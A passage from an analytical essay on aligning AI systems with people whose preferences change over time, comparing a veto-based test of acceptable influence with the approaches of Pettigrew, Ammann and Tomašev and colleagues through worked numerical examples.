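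**A restricted set.** Here the developers decide which of the person's states to consider. Excluding manipulated states doesn't help in Diana's case, because nobody manipulated her into being tired, so they would need another reason to disregard her present wishes. *Constructive Alignment* offers a possible one by dividing preferences into four layers: immediate wants, practical goals, long-term commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. Developers could ignore objections that express only immediate wants. That might exclude tired Diana's reward function and keep natural Bob's, since his dislike of conspiracy theories probably belongs to a deeper layer. Favoring lasting preferences over passing ones is often sensible, but a person who is ill may also express her need for rest as an immediate want.

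*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) instead proposes sorting changes in moral preferences by their causes. Developers should ideally account for legitimate changes but might ignore illegitimate ones, and they need to understand the mechanism behind a change to tell which kind it is. The paper suggests reweighting methods for legitimate changes and noise-resistant training for random variation. The gains and transition probabilities in a DR-MDP don't describe the mechanism behind a change, so developers would have to investigate it separately.

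Reward functions could also score changes in the person, as Carroll and colleagues suggest. If tired Diana gives $v$ points to each nudge for making or keeping her energised, each nudge has a gain of $v - 110$ under her tired reward function, so nudging passes once $v$ reaches 110. Natural Bob would presumably give a negative score to becoming a conspiracy theorist, which would make influencing him even less acceptable. This version keeps the veto and adds information the original scores left out, so it can show that Diana's two selves agree on balance.

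It also requires a judgement about how much a person's views on being changed should count against her other preferences. Those views can change too, and people may not be able to express them as points. Pettigrew considers higher-order utilities of this sort in his work on changing selves and doesn't find them a convincing solution.

A simpler variant lets people waive their own future objections. Alice did this when she asked her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. If her waiver counts, the assistant may refuse the burger even though carefree Alice objects. Developers then have to accept that an earlier self may bind a later one, and set limits on how far. This seems the easiest of these changes to defend, because the user makes the judgement instead of the developers. But it does nothing for people who never asked for help, such as the man with depression who wants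 everyone to leave him alone.

### Three responses to the veto

Carroll and colleagues reply that if a system has no room for unambiguously good actions, this may be a reason to reconsider building it at all. The reply is convincing for a product whose only effect is to turn people into conspiracy theorists. It is less convincing for education, therapy or help with addiction, where the purpose is to change people and some version of the person may well object. Few people would close a clinic merely because some patients, in some state of mind, would rather it didn't exist. *Constructive Alignment* points out that many institutions shape preferences deliberately. Public health campaigns, for example, treat the desire to smoke as something to change.

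There is also a practical weakness, which Carroll and colleagues acknowledge in a different context. Companies that develop AI systems often have economic incentives that conflict with users' well-being. A company that profits from influence is the least likely to treat a failed test as a reason to stop.

The result also depends on how much else a system does. Suppose Bob's assistant also saves him time, which is worth 220 points under both of his reward functions. It can now pass without showing him any conspiracy videos, but because UD compares totals, it can also pass while showing them on two steps out of ten. Its gain is then $220 - 220 = 0$ under his natural reward function and $220 + 400 = 620$ under his influenced one. A general assistant can therefore influence him and still pass because unrelated benefits offset the loss, whereas a single-purpose system would fail if it influenced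 him at all. Developers could prevent this by testing each service separately, provided the services don't affect one another.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew asks which values people should use when a decision may change what they value. He wrote the book after a long period of trying to decide whether to adopt a child. His current values might favour remaining child-free, while the values he would have as a parent might favour adopting. He argues that in such cases a person should treat himself as a collective of selves with different values, and weigh those selves instead of giving each a veto. His weighted average, the Aggregate Utility Solution, also includes past selves, as Tomašev and colleagues note.

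Suppose a person's present self scores adoption 10 points below staying child-free, and their future self as a parent scores it 40 points above. Under UD, with staying child-free as inaction, the present self's score would rule out adoption. On Pettigrew's approach, the person should adopt if their present self has less than 80% of the weight. Pettigrew's approach seems much better for decisions about parenthood, since few people would want their present self to have a veto over every change in their values.

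It doesn't follow that an AI system should weigh selves in the same way. A person who decides to adopt risks his own future, but a company that changes its users risks theirs and may profit from the result, which seems to justify a stricter rule for the company. Pettigrew does apply his account to nudges, where one party influences another, but the weights then matter even more, and the nudging party shouldn't choose them. A weighted sum also doesn't separately account for a person's right to refuse. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) notes that the questions changing preferences raise about autonomy "have hardly been considered at all".

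In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Nora Ammann argues that human values can change in both legitimate and illegitimate ways, so AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. She suggests that legitimacy depends largely on how much the person directs the process and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it. Someone who suspects there is more to jazz than they can hear, and listens for weeks until they love it, has changed legitimately. Someone who comes to love jazz because a cult used drugs and psychological pressure on them has not, although both end up with the same taste.

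This account could distinguish between Bob and Diana, but only by using facts that their reward tables leave out, such as whether Diana chose the trainer, understands what it does and can switch it off. Bob's change may be largely legitimate if he searches for conspiracy videos himself and can stop at any time. A trainer that wears Diana down with guilt may not be acceptable, even if she is grateful later.

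The duty not to prevent legitimate change is a useful corrective to UD, which treats the failure to help as harmless. Tomašev and colleagues show in a mathematical model how an assistant can hold people back. The assistant keeps an estimate of its user's values, which moves a fraction $\lambda$ of the way towards her actual values at each step, and its influence pulls her a fraction $\alpha$ of the way back towards the estimate. She also learns from experience, which moves her a fraction $w$ of the way towards the values that suit current conditions. If those conditions drift by $v$ per step, and one leaves out social influence and random variation, their equations imply that her values eventually lag behind by

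$$\frac{v}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right).$$

With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the lag is three times what it would be without the assistant. The model's equations are assumed, as is the idea that one set of values suits the conditions best, so the model only illustrates a possible mechanism. An idle system has $\alpha = 0$ and adds no lag. Inaction therefore doesn't freeze people's values, but it withholds help from someone who wants to change and can't do it alone.

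Judging the process also has gaps. A person can freely take up a pastime that every version of her would come to regret, and an assistant that helped her do it would pass a test of legitimacy but fail UD. Developers could require both tests, but Diana would still get no nudges. Or they could let a legitimate process lift the veto, so that nudges are acceptable if she asked for them while energised and can turn them off. The hardest cases lie between free choice and coercion. Ammann describes someone who becomes obsessed with jazz after a recommender system keeps suggesting videos about it. Nobody forced him to watch, but he never set out to like jazz, and the company that runs the system was mostly pursuing its own interests. Ammann finds this case neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate, and much of the influence of AI products is probably similar.
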